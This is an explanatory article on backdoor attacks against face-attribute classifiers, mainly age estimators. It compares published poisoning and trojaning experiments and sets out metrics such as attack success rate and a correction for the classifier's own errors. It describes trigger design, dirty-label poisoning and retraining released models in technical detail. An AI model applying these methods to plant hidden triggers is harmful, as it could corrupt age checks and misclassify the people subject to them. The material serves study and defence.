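# Backdoor poisoning of face-attribute classifiers

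## What a backdoor in a face-attribute classifier is

A backdoor is a hidden rule inside a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker fixed in advance. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in neural networks in 2017, and their first test cases included face models, mostly ones that identify individuals. A face-attribute classifier instead assigns a face image to a category such as an age range, a gender or an expression, regardless of who the person is. The same attacks work on it in principle, but its classes, labels and ordinary mistakes are different, which affects both the attack and how to measure it.

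### Attributes and identities

*FATE* (Hanaoka, 2025), a presentation on the face tests of the US standards institute NIST, separates recognition (who is in an image) from analysis (anything else about the face). Attribute classifiers belong to analysis. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) lists gender, race, age, emotion and expression among the traits they predict. CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, labels every image with 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling or has blond hair. A model that predicts all of them gives 40 answers for each face, while an age classifier usually picks one of eight or nine age ranges.

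An identity recogniser treats each person as a separate class. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a recogniser that distinguished 1,283 people, with an average of roughly 470 images of each. Other recognisers cover many thousands of people, with a few photographs of each. By contrast, Kärkkäinen and Joo's dataset has nine age groups, with an average of about 12,000 images in each.

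The labels differ too. A face-recognition label records who is in the photograph, and a wrong name is a clerical error. A person's age is also a fact, but someone who labels a stranger's photograph "25 to 32" has to estimate it, and two careful people can disagree. Neighbouring age ranges are also harder to tell apart than most pairs of people, so even a clean age classifier makes many mistakes. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested seven models on unaltered photographs of children aged 6 to 12. The weakest model classified 68% of them as under 13, and the strongest 98%. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' clean recogniser chose the right name out of 1,283 for 97.83% of photographs.

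### The datasets

Four public collections supply most of the training and test images for work on face attributes.

| Dataset | Face images | Age labels | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 26,580 | Eight ranges: 0–2, 4–6, 8–13 and 15–20, then 25–32, 38–43, 48–53 and 60–100 | Gender |
| UTKFace | About 24,000 | Single years, 0 to 116 | Gender, race |
| FairFace | 108,501 | Nine ranges, from 0–2 to 70 and over | Gender, race |
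| CelebA | About 200,000 | One yes-or-no attribute, "young" | 39 more yes-or-no attributes |

Adience's age ranges have gaps between them, so a person of 22 or 35 has no correct class. FairFace's ranges have no gaps. Kärkkäinen and Joo had three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judge the race, gender and age group of each face, so a FairFace age is an estimate from a photograph. If two workers agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and the researchers discarded the image if these could not agree either. The labels were still noisy, so Kärkkäinen and Joo trained a model on them, ran it over the same images and rechecked by hand every case where its prediction differed from the label.

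UTKFace gives ages in single years, but this makes its labels more precise only in format. Kärkkäinen and Joo list its image sources as the web and two older collections, MORPH and CACD, and a picture from the web does not usually come with a date of birth. Sarridis and colleagues nevertheless treat the ages as exact.

### Age estimation in use

Age is currently the most consequential attribute, because new laws require shops and websites to check it. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) mentions alcohol sales and online access as typical uses. In Britain, a social media ban for under-16s is due to start in March 2027, and Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) deals with how services can tell whether a user is old enough. Ofcom backs four methods, according to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026): facial age estimation,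 photo ID matching, bank records and digital ID services. Because face estimates can be off by a few years, Ofcom suggests that platforms add a second method.

In NIST tables that Hanaoka and colleagues updated in August 2025, an algorithm from Innovatrics misjudged the ages of people aged 18 to 24 by an average of 1.9 years on police mugshots, and one from Regula by 2.6 years on visa photographs. The kind of photograph can make a large difference. Another algorithm's average error was 2.8 years on mugshots and 10.5 on visa photographs. Hanaoka and colleagues also report differences between groups, from 1.8 years for men born in Eastern Europe to 3.3 for women born in East Africa.

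Errors and the gaps between groups are both shrinking in the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers the May 2026 results. NIST's "Challenge 25" test measures how often an algorithm passes an under-age face as over 25. The lowest rate in May was about 1.7%.

All these figures come from tests in which nobody tried to fool the system. Hanaoka and colleagues exclude disguises, cosmetics and other attempts to fool the camera. A competent attacker would also try to preserve the classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a good score on them does not rule out a backdoor.

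### The formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for an image, y(x) for its correct class and t for the target class, meaning the answer that the attacker wants. Let A(x, s) be the function that stamps the trigger s on the image x. An ideal backdoor meets two conditions at once:

- f(A(x, s)) = t for every image x whose correct class is not t
- f(x) = y(x) for every image x without the trigger

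The trigger can be a stamp, such as a sticker in one corner or a pair of glasses over the eyes. Chen and colleagues also tried mixing a second picture s into the whole image x, with A(x, s) = α·s + (1 − α)·x, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how visible the trigger is. At α = 0.2, a pattern of random dots is hard for a person to notice.

Real attacks meet the conditions only approximately. For stamped images, Chen and colleagues ask for a high probability of the target class, for instance above 90%. The condition on clean images also needs loosening, because even age classifiers without a backdoor don't satisfy it. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) instead ask that the backdoored model be about as accurate on clean images as the same model without the attack.

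### BadNets: poisoning step by step

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *BadNets*, beginning with handwritten digits. Their trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner, where the clean images are always dark. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies and changed the copies' labels, so that a 7 with the bright pixel might be labeled "4". They then trained an ordinary small network on the original images and the copies together. In some runs they had to adjust training settings, such as the step size, before the training error settled.

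This is dirty-label poisoning: the altered images carry the target label although they show something else. (In clean-label poisoning every altered image keeps its correct label.)

The backdoor works because training adjusts the network's weights to make the total error over all examples small. Guo and colleagues write that total as two sums, one over the clean images and one over the poisoned ones. A network can reduce both sums only if it classifies ordinary digits correctly and treats the bright pixel as an exception. The exception is easy to learn because the pixel looks the same every time, while handwritten 7s vary from writer to writer, and the poisoned images are always relabeled by the same rule. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the network that responded specifically to the trigger.

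Across all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit, error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and in some cases it was slightly lower. On stamped images, the network failed to output the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A customer who tested such a model only on clean images would have no reason to reject it. Poisoning more of the training set made the backdoor more reliable but increased error on clean images, and poisoning 10% was already enough for the attack to work.

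The results for traffic signs were rougher but probably more relevant to faces, which also vary in size and angle. The network had three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was an image of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs, depending on which image was used. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

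Average accuracy on clean signs barely changed when the trigger was the square or the flower, but fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with the bomb. The bomb caused a much larger drop on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, where accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Attribute classifiers also have few classes, so it seems wise to check clean accuracy for each class.

Gu and colleagues then reused the network to classify Swedish signs. They kept its feature extractor, the earlier layers that turn an image into numbers for a final layer to classify, and retrained the remaining layers on clean images of those signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network retrained from one that never had a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived retraining on clean data, but in a weaker form.

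### Measuring an attack

A few fixed measures make such results comparable. The table below illustrates them with an invented age classifier that has three classes. The target class is "40 and over", and the classifier labels each of ten faces twice.

| Face | Correct class | Prediction without trigger | Prediction with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 20 | Under 20 | 40 and over |
| B | Under 20 | Under 20 | 40 and over |
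| C | Under 20 | 20–39 | 40 and over |
| D | 20–39 | 20–39 | 40 and over |
| E | 20–39 | 20–39 | 20–39 |
| F | 20–39 | 40 and over | 40 and over |
| G | 40 and over | 40 and over | 40 and over |
| H | 40 and over | 40 and over | 40 and over |
| I | 40 and over | 20–39 | 40 and over |
| J | 40 and over | 40 and over | 40 and over |

*Clean accuracy* is the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. The model misclassified C, F and I, so its clean accuracy is 70%.

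*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues count only images from other classes, which here means A to F. The model classified five of these six as "40 and over", so the ASR is 83%. Including G to J would misleadingly raise it to 90%, because those four already belong to the target class. This error would make little difference in a classifier with 1,283 names, but it matters with only three age ranges.

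Face F counts as a success for the attacker, although the classifier had already put it in the target class without any trigger. The *no-trigger target rate* is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class when no trigger is present. Here it is one in six, or 17%.

The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. A training set with 950 clean images and 50 poisoned ones has a poisoning rate of 5%. Guo and colleagues also compute the rate within a single class. If 200 of the clean images show people aged 40 and over, and all 50 poisoned images carry that label, the rate within that class is 50 out of 250, or 20%.

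### Fifty-seven images among 600,000

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how low the poisoning rate can go. Their attacker might be an insider on a data-collection team who can add some images to the training set but knows neither the other images nor the network's design. They trained a face recogniser called DeepID on video frames of 1,283 people, taken from a collection of around 600,000 frames. To poison an image, they pasted a picture of a pair of glasses over the face as the trigger. They labelled every poisoned image with the same target person's name.

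With medium-sized glasses, poisoning 57 images, about 0.01% of the training data, gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, so it didn't reveal the attack. Wearing a different pair of glasses never activated the backdoor.

The attack's success depended heavily on which glasses served as the trigger. In a stealthier version, Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the training images and used them at full strength only in the test. With 57 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time with purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time with large black-framed glasses. It took 577 poisoned images to bring every pair above 90%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

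Tests with real glasses worn by real people also gave uneven results. Five friends of the researchers posed in sunglasses and in reading glasses, from five angles. For two of the friends, 40 poisoned images were enough for the sunglasses to trigger the backdoor in every photograph. For the other three, the attack success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images.

The 57 poisoned images are only 0.01% of the whole collection, but they make up about a tenth of the class for an average person, who has 470 or so images. In an age group of 12,000 images, they would make up half of one per cent, so the number 57 doesn't carry straight over to age.

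### Three routes to a wrong answer

Both attacks poison the training data, but the attackers differ in how much else they control. In Chen and colleagues' scenario, an insider contributes images and the victim trains the model. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the attacker trains the model, for example as a cloud service, and can change any part of the process. Guo and colleagues call these partial and full control. Under full control, the customer can examine only the finished model because the attacker keeps the training data.

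An attacker can also start from a finished model and retrain it or change its weights directly. Liu and colleagues used this approach in 2018 to put a backdoor into an age classifier. The attacker doesn't need the original training data but does need access to the model, which Chen and colleagues consider hard to get. They add that the change may not survive if the owner retrains the model. The result is still a backdoor, because the definition depends only on how f behaves.

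An *adversarial example* involves no tampering with the model. In the classic case, someone makes a change to an image that is too small to notice, and the network misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues compare such images to bugs in a program written without bad intent. Sarridis and colleagues tested a much cruder change. They digitally drew beard stubble on photographs of children and counted how many faces moved from "under 13" to "13 or over". On two of the three datasets, 61% of the children whom MiVOLO, an age estimator, had first classified correctly were reclassified as "13 or over". The average over all seven models was 21%, and LLaVA-1.6, a general model that answers questions about images, never went above 7.3%. Nobody had poisoned these models. They had learned the real association between stubble and adulthood from clean data.

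One can tell a backdoor from an adversarial example by running the same altered images through a model that the attacker never touched. In Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment, a clean network still recognised 81% of stop signs with the yellow square attached, while a network with a backdoor for giving any wrong answer recognised fewer than 1%. The test is harder to apply to faces because glasses, make-up and facial hair carry real information about age and gender, so a trigger of that sort may push even a clean classifier part of the way towards the target class.

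## The same attack on a face recogniser and an age classifier

Running the same attack on a face recogniser and an age classifier can show how identity and age differ. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) came close to this in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. They applied one method to five networks, including a face recogniser and an age classifier, and varied the trigger in the same ways on both. The other three networks handled spoken numbers, the tone of sentences and steering in a driving simulator. The work began as a technical report at Purdue University and appeared at NDSS, a security conference, in 2018. Both face networks date from 2015 and are small by current standards, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

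The attacker in this experiment downloads a published model, changes its weights and republishes it, without poisoning any training data. The victim is whoever downloads the altered copy. The scenario is realistic because people often share models but rarely share their training data. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues mention a Mozilla speech recogniser that was downloaded more than 16,000 times in two months.

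### How the attack works

The attacker first computes a trigger. Gu and colleagues could use an arbitrary yellow square on their stop signs because the network learned the square during its ordinary training. An arbitrary pattern works badly on a model that has already been trained. According to Liu and colleagues, a logo tends to have a small effect on many neurons. Retraining has to change many weights to turn those effects into a reliable signal, which makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

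They therefore looked for a pattern to which the model already responded strongly. They fixed the outline of the trigger, called the mask, and chose one neuron in an inner layer of the network. Then they adjusted the colours inside the mask to push that neuron's output as high as possible. Write n(s) for the neuron's output when the network receives the trigger s, and v for the high value that the attacker wants. The procedure searches for the s that makes this error as small as possible:

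(v − n(s))²

It does so by gradient descent, which normally adjusts a network's weights through small, repeated corrections. Here it adjusts the pixels instead and leaves the weights fixed.

The choice of neuron matters because some neurons hardly respond to anything inside the mask. The researchers picked the neuron with the strongest connections to the preceding layer. In the face recogniser, the trigger raised that neuron's output from 0 to 107, while the output of a randomly chosen neuron stayed at 0. The backdoor built on the well-connected neuron had an attack success rate of 91.6%, compared with 47.4% for the random one, and a clean accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 57.3%. The researchers also tried tuning the trigger to excite the target person's output directly. The attack success rate was then 18.7%, compared with 100% using an inner neuron in the same test.

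In the second step, the attacker, who lacks the original photographs, creates substitute images for retraining that preserve the model's existing abilities. Liu and colleagues reconstructed these images from the model. For the recogniser, they started with the average of many faces from an unrelated public collection and adjusted its pixels until the network assigned the picture to a chosen person with a confidence close to 1. They repeated this for every class. The resulting pictures usually look nothing like the person, but the researchers report that retraining on them gives about the same accuracy as retraining on the real ones. In one test, smoothing out harsh differences between neighbouring pixels raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%.

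In the third step, the attacker retrains the model on two copies of each substitute image. The copy without the trigger is labelled with its own class, and the copy with the trigger is labelled with the target class. Dirty-label poisoning uses the same relabelling, but here the attacker applies it to a small set of images they made. Retraining changes only the layers after the chosen neuron. It strengthens the connection between that neuron and the target class, and weakens other connections to the target class so that ordinary faces aren't assigned to it.

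Both attacks ran on a laptop. The attack on the age classifier took about seven hours. The attack on the face recogniser took about three and a half days, most of it spent reconstructing images for the recogniser's many classes.

### The two models

The recogniser was VGG-Face, from *Deep Face Recognition* (Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman), which was trained on 2.6 million photographs of 2,622 people. The age classifier was a simple network from *Age and Gender Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Levi and Hassner, 2015), designed to learn from a limited number of images. Levi and Hassner tested it on the Adience dataset, which has eight age ranges.

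| | Face recogniser | Age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2,622 people | 8 age ranges |
| Images in the collection | 2.6 million | 26,580 |
| Average images per class | About 1,000 | About 3,300 |
| Layers | 38 | 19 |
| Neurons | 15.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Clean accuracy before the attack | 78.0% | 55.8% |
| Clean accuracy after the attack | 75.4% | 55.6% |

The accuracies after the attack come from Liu and colleagues' summary of results, and other versions of the trigger lowered accuracy more. The recogniser's 78.0% measures how often it chose the right name out of 2,622. Parkhi and colleagues report 98.95% for the same network on a much easier task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

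A backdoor in a face recogniser lets anyone with the trigger pass for one particular person, while a backdoor in an age classifier changes which age group people are assigned to. *FIDA* (2026), which presents an attack on feature extractors for faces, describes the harm in demographic classification as members of one group being systematically misclassified as another, which could corrupt statistics or decisions. For identity verification and access control, it lists denial of service among the dangers.

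### Fading the trigger

Liu and colleagues made the trigger progressively more transparent, retraining each model separately for each level of transparency, and measured how often the attack still worked. At 0% transparency the trigger hides the pixels beneath it, and at 70% the area inside the mask is a blend of 30% trigger and 70% original photograph. These settings correspond to α = 1 and α = 0.3 in the formula that Chen and colleagues used. The table gives results for images from each model's original data.

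| Transparency | Identity: ASR | Identity: clean accuracy | Age: ASR | Age: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 72.0% | 100% | 55.4% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 71.7% | 100% | 52.3% |
| 50% | 59.2% | 72.0% | 100% | 49.9% |
| 70% | 36.2% | 71.8% | 95.3% | 53.7% |

The attack succeeded almost every time on both models when the trigger was opaque. At 70% transparency, it failed on nearly two thirds of images against the recogniser but on fewer than one in twenty against the age classifier. The recogniser's clean accuracy hardly changed. The age classifier's fell and then partly recovered, which doesn't suggest a simple effect of transparency.

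The paper's summary of results makes this contrast easy to miss. It lists both face models under 70% transparency, with attack success rates of 95.5% and 100%, but neither is the 70% result in the detailed results. There, the 95.5% belongs to a trigger shaped like Apple's logo, and the 100% matches the result for a square trigger.

### Size, shape and number of neurons

Other changes to the trigger also did more to weaken the attack on identity than the attack on age.

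| Setting | Identity: ASR | Identity: clean accuracy | Age: ASR | Age: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of the image covered* | | | | |
| 4% | 71.5% | 55.2% | 100% | 54.0% |
| 7% | 98.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 100% | 78.0% | 100% | 55.7% |
| *Shape of the mask* | | | | |
| Square | 86.8% | 71.7% | 100% | 55.6% |
| Apple logo | 95.5% | 75.4% | 100% | 54.9% |
| Watermark | 59.1% | 74.8% | 98.8% | 44.7% |
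| *Neurons used* | | | | |
| One | 86.8% | 71.7% | 98.4% | 53.0% |
| Two | 81.3% | 71.5% | 98.0% | 49.1% |
| All | 53.4% | 62.2% | 86.1% | 45.0% |

Comparisons are safest within each group of three rows. The recogniser's results for the 7% trigger match those for the opaque one, and its results for the square match those for 30% transparency, so the researchers seem to have used different default settings for different groups.

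Trigger size had the largest effect on the recogniser's clean accuracy. Shrinking the trigger from 10% to 4% of the image lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points and the attack success rate by 28.5 points, so the attack was less reliable and easier to detect from the recogniser's mistakes on clean images. The same change lowered the age classifier's clean accuracy by 1.7 points and did not reduce its attack success rate.

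Liu and colleagues attribute the watermark's poor result on the recogniser to the network's pooling layers. These layers keep only the strongest value from each small region, so a trigger spread thinly over the whole picture often gets lost. The researchers call the age results consistent with the identity results, but the watermark affected the two models differently. It made the attack on the recogniser unreliable and barely reduced clean accuracy. On the age classifier, the attack still worked 98.8% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by 11.1 points, which the model's owner might well notice.

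Building the trigger around more neurons made the attack less effective on both models, which the researchers attribute to neurons that are hard to excite. Neurons in a middle layer worked best for both tasks. Across all the settings in the two tables, the attack success rate never fell below 86.1% for age but fell as low as 36.2% for identity.

Even a clumsy attack would go unnoticed in some uses of a recogniser. The researchers checked whether the altered recogniser still produced similar numbers for different photographs of the same stranger. Many systems compare faces this way. The recogniser scored 91.6% before the attack and between 89.0% and 91.6% afterwards. The version with the 4% trigger lost 22.8 points of clean accuracy but only 1.5 points on this test.

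### One-off accuracy

So far, clean accuracy for age has counted only the exact range as correct. Because neighbouring ranges are easy to confuse, researchers often also report one-off accuracy, which accepts the range on either side as well. If the eight Adience ranges are numbered from 1 to 8, with r the correct range and p the model's prediction, exact accuracy counts the images for which p = r, and one-off accuracy counts those for which |p − r| ≤ 1. For a man of 30, whose correct range is 25–32, predictions of 15–20 and 38–43 also count as correct under one-off accuracy, but a prediction of 0–2 does not.

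With the square trigger, the backdoor lowered exact accuracy on clean images from 55.8% to 55.6%, a fall of 0.2 points. One-off accuracy fell by 8.5 points, from 89.1% to 80.6%. Subtracting exact accuracy from one-off accuracy gives the share of near misses, and everything else is a larger error:

| Prediction on clean images | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Correct range | 55.8% | 55.6% |
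| Neighbouring range | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Further away | 10.9% | 19.4% |

The larger errors nearly doubled. Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested the released versions of both models in *Trembling triggers* and describe an age test set of 1,000 images. In a set of that size, the fall in exact accuracy amounts to two faces and the fall in one-off accuracy to 85 faces.

The target class probably explains much of this. In the released age model, the target is 0–2, the youngest range. Pasquini and Böhme found that the model assigned at least 40% of images to that range even with the trigger completely covered. Suppose the original classifier put a 30-year-old in the range 38–43 and the altered one puts him in 0–2. Exact accuracy stays the same, because both predictions are wrong, but one-off accuracy falls.

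Borderline cases can't fully explain the age classifier's lost accuracy, although Liu and colleagues blame them for most of the loss across their models. A borderline face would normally slip into a neighbouring age range, which one-off accuracy still counts as correct. Yet one-off accuracy fell by at least 8.5 points in every setting they tried. With the largest trigger, it fell by 11.5 points, while exact accuracy fell by only 0.1.

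This makes one-off accuracy a useful extra check for anyone who knows the original model's score on the same images, even if they don't know the trigger. The check would presumably be less sensitive if the attacker chose a target class in the middle of the scale, because more of the misclassified faces would then be only one range away from the correct one. The researchers' proposed defence also depends on which classes a model wrongly predicts.

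### Why a faint trigger still worked on age

Liu and colleagues argue that transparency affects the two networks differently because a recogniser needs many more facial features to determine whether a face belongs to a specific person than an age classifier uses. They did not measure how many features either network used. Their explanation is plausible, though, because a faint trigger would have to outweigh all the facial details that identify the person correctly.

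Their results on strangers are hard to reconcile with it. They put the trigger on images from each model's original data and on photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection that shares no people with the recogniser's training data. At 70% transparency, the recogniser assigned 91.0% of these strangers to the target person, compared with 36.2% of the people it was trained to name. The age classifier assigned 93.4% of the strangers to its target range. At 50% transparency, the recogniser's figure for strangers was 98.7% and the age classifier's was 99.9%. In the other settings, the recogniser's figure was 100%, even with the small trigger and the watermark.

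So the large difference between identity and age almost disappears when the faces are unfamiliar. The recogniser processes a stranger's face through the same layers as any other, so if having many features were enough to protect it, strangers' faces should have been protected too. But strangers have no correct answer among the 2,622 names. In one demonstration, the original recogniser identified the actress Abigail Breslin, who was in its training data, with a confidence of 0.99. For Jennifer Lopez and Ridley Scott, who were not, its best guesses had confidences of only 0.33 and 0.05. In such cases, a trigger has only a weak prediction to override. Pasquini and Böhme also found higher attack success rates on strangers when they tested the released recogniser, and suggest that changes to the trigger may have mattered less there because familiar face information was absent.

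An earlier, failed version of the attack supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues first tried retraining the recogniser on photographs of strangers with the trigger, without any reconstructed images. The retrained model assigned 99% of those strangers to the target person but only 36% of the people in its original data. They argued that the values the model had originally learned for a familiar person far outweighed the small changes from retraining.

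The same account would fit the results on transparency. The trigger has to outweigh the evidence for the correct class, so a faint trigger is enough where that evidence is weak. The age classifier picks the right range only 56% of the time, so the evidence is probably weak for many faces. This is an inference, since an inaccurate model can still be confident and the researchers do not report the age model's confidence. One could also repair the original explanation by saying that facial features protect a recogniser only when they match someone it has learned. But then the number of features matters less than how strongly they favour one class.

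This experiment can't confirm either explanation, because the two models differ in too many other ways. The recogniser has 328 times as many classes, twice as many layers and about 15 times as many neurons. Its training set was roughly a hundred times larger, and its accuracy was higher. The triggers also differed, because the method computes a new pattern for each network. In the researchers' examples, the trigger raised the chosen neuron's output to between 95 and 129 in the recogniser, and to between 28 and 60 in the age classifier. Those values are on different scales, so they can't be used to compare the triggers' strength. Pasquini and Böhme likewise caution that the two tasks differ in architecture, trigger pattern, number of classes and difficulty.

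The attack success rates are not quite comparable either, because the age model often predicts the target class even without the trigger, which inflates its figures. A recogniser with 2,622 classes is much less likely to predict the target class by accident, unless its errors are also concentrated in that class.

A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice on one set of photographs, once to predict names and once to predict ages, and use the same trigger for both. Researchers could then change the number of classes while keeping accuracy similar, or change accuracy while keeping the number of classes fixed. They would also need to test familiar and unfamiliar people separately, because the recogniser's results depended heavily on that difference.

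Newer age classifiers offer another way to distinguish between the explanations. Sarridis and colleagues describe a shift from older methods to deep convolutional networks, transformers (networks that relate different parts of an image to one another) and models that learn from images and text together. MiVOLO, for instance, uses both the face and the body. HyperAI's leaderboard for Adience, *Age And Gender Classification On Adience Age*, lists accuracies of 49.5% for Levi and Hassner's network, 69.4% for a recent version of MiVOLO and 84.9% for the highest entry. If faint triggers work on age classifiers because age takes few features to estimate, better accuracy alone should offer little protection. If they work because the evidence for the correct age range is weak, they should succeed less often on the more accurate models, at least for faces that those models classify with confidence.

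## Separating the trigger's effect from the classifier's own errors

The near-perfect attack success rates in the original age experiment came from tests in which the trigger looked just as it had during retraining. A printed trigger held up to a camera may be tilted, too small, badly lit or partly hidden. Pasquini and Böhme therefore tested altered triggers on the models that Liu and colleagues had backdoored by retraining and then released. For the face recogniser, the results mostly show how much the trigger can be altered and still work. The age classifier, however, often gave the attacker's answer even without a trigger.

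### Altering the trigger

Pasquini and Böhme had two backdoored recognisers available and chose the one with a square trigger because its attack success rate was higher. They used 2,622 photographs, one for each person the model can recognise, and another 1,000 of people outside that set. In each test they altered the trigger, blended it into the photograph at 70% opacity and recorded the model's output. They did not retrain the model on the altered triggers.

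With the unaltered trigger, the recogniser identified 89% of the known people as the target person and 10% correctly. Most alterations to the trigger reduced misidentifications as the target and increased correct identifications, so the recogniser usually identified the person correctly again once the trigger stopped working.

Covering part of the trigger weakened the attack. Removing the inner part or the upper left corner weakened it much more than removing the same number of pixels at random. Removing the outer part or the lower right corner had about the same effect as random removal.

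Displacing the trigger also generally weakened the attack, although moving it towards the centre of the image made the attack stronger. The attack success rate peaked locally whenever the shift was a multiple of eight pixels. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of eight by eight pixels, so a trigger shifted by a multiple of eight keeps its alignment with the blocks, which the researchers think could explain the peaks. When they repeated the tests without the final round of JPEG compression, the results changed by less than two percentage points in every case.

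Shrinking the trigger hurt the attack much more than enlarging it. Rotating it had similar effects in either direction, and brightening it had an effect similar to darkening it. Changing its sharpness had almost no effect, and extra contrast or opacity helped the attack. The attack success rate stayed at or above 50% under every alteration too slight to see. On strangers, the rate started close to 100% and generally fell more slowly.

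### Faces that the trigger did not touch

The trigger always occupied the same area of the image, while the position and size of the face varied. Pasquini and Böhme used a program that locates facial features to sort the 2,622 photographs by how much the trigger overlapped the face. The attack worked clearly better on photographs where the trigger did not overlap the face at all.

It would be natural to conclude that the trigger works best when it leaves the face alone, and the researchers do say that the lack of overlap improved the attack. But the gap became even wider when they removed the trigger completely, so at least part of it must have another cause. They then ran the original and the backdoored recogniser on the same photographs without any trigger:

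| Photographs without a trigger | Area misses the face | Area touches the edge of the face | Area covers the edge and the mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: clean accuracy | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Original model: assigned to target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Backdoored model: clean accuracy | 48% | 95% | 91% |
| Backdoored model: assigned to target | 32% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers suspect that the original recogniser had trouble with small faces, which the trigger area tends to miss. It got nearly half of these photographs wrong but did not mistake them for the target person. After the attack, the model identified almost a third of them as that person. The retraining seems to have redirected mistakes that the model was already making. The attacker caused this shift, but not through the trigger, which was absent.

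The backdoored model's clean accuracy was about 75% overall, so roughly two fifths of the photographs must belong to the group with 48% accuracy. The estimated no-trigger target rate for the whole set is therefore about 15%.

### Printed triggers

To test whether the digital results carry over to real objects, Pasquini and Böhme printed the square trigger, mounted it on a rigid backing and attached a handle. Eight volunteers posed in front of a webcam in various places and lighting conditions. A program first took an ordinary picture of each person and pasted the digital trigger into it at several positions, sizes and angles. The volunteer then held the printed trigger in the same positions, guided by a red frame on the screen.

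The printed and digital triggers had similar attack success rates. The model was usually less confident on images with the printed trigger, but this varied from person to person. For one volunteer, confidence was lower even with the trigger in its normal position. For another, it was lower only when the trigger was farther from that position.

None of the eight was among the people the model could identify, so the trial tested the easier case, in which even altered triggers tend to work. It did not measure how often a printed trigger would override a correct identification.

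### The age results

Pasquini and Böhme tested the released age classifier with the same alterations, using 1,000 images. They describe the task as having seven age ranges but list eight, which match the ranges in Adience, so "seven" is presumably a slip. The target class is ages 0–2.

Even with the unaltered trigger, the attack success rate was below 85%. It fell less steeply than the recogniser's as the alterations became stronger, and it never dropped below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. Which part of the trigger was covered made little difference, and moving the trigger towards the centre no longer helped.

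When the trigger was completely covered, the model's predictions of 0–2 were its own errors, so they are not evidence that the age backdoor is unusually robust. The original classifier had a clean accuracy of only about 55%, possibly in part because of wrong labels, and after the attack almost all the mistakes went to the target class. This also explains the gentle slope, since the attack success rate could fall by only about 45 points before it reached the level that the model produced without the trigger.

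### Correcting the attack success rate

Let s be the attack success rate and b the no-trigger target rate, both measured on images from classes other than the target. Out of 100 such images, the model already assigns 100b to the target class, which leaves 100(1 − b) for the trigger to convert. If the images already in the target class stay there, the trigger accounts for the other 100(s − b) successes. The share it converts is therefore:

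(s − b) / (1 − b)

For the age classifier, s = 0.85 and b = 0.40 give:

(0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Both inputs are rounded bounds. The attack success rate, s, was below 0.85, and the rate without a trigger, b, was at least 0.40. A lower s or a higher b would reduce the result, so 0.75 is an upper bound. For example, s = 0.82 and b = 0.43 would give 0.68.

The same calculation for the recogniser, with s = 0.89 and b estimated at 0.15, gives 0.87. The raw attack success rates of the two models differ by about 4 points, but the corrected figures differ by about 12. The correction matters even more when an alteration disables the trigger, because s then equals b and the formula gives zero, while the raw attack success rate for age is still 40%.

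The formula assumes that the trigger never moves an image out of the target class. The trigger could do this, for example, by covering a feature that had led the model to classify an adult as an infant. It must then have converted more of the remaining images to reach the same total, so the formula understates its effect. A tester can avoid the assumption by classifying each image with and without the trigger and counting the images that change class. In the earlier example with ten faces, the classifier put five of the six people under 40 outside the target class without the trigger, and the trigger converted four of those five, or 80%. The formula gives the same result because face F stayed in the target class.

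### Leaving out the target class

Both rates should leave out test images that truly belong to the target class, because the classifier is right to put them there with or without a trigger. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same rule as Guo and colleagues.

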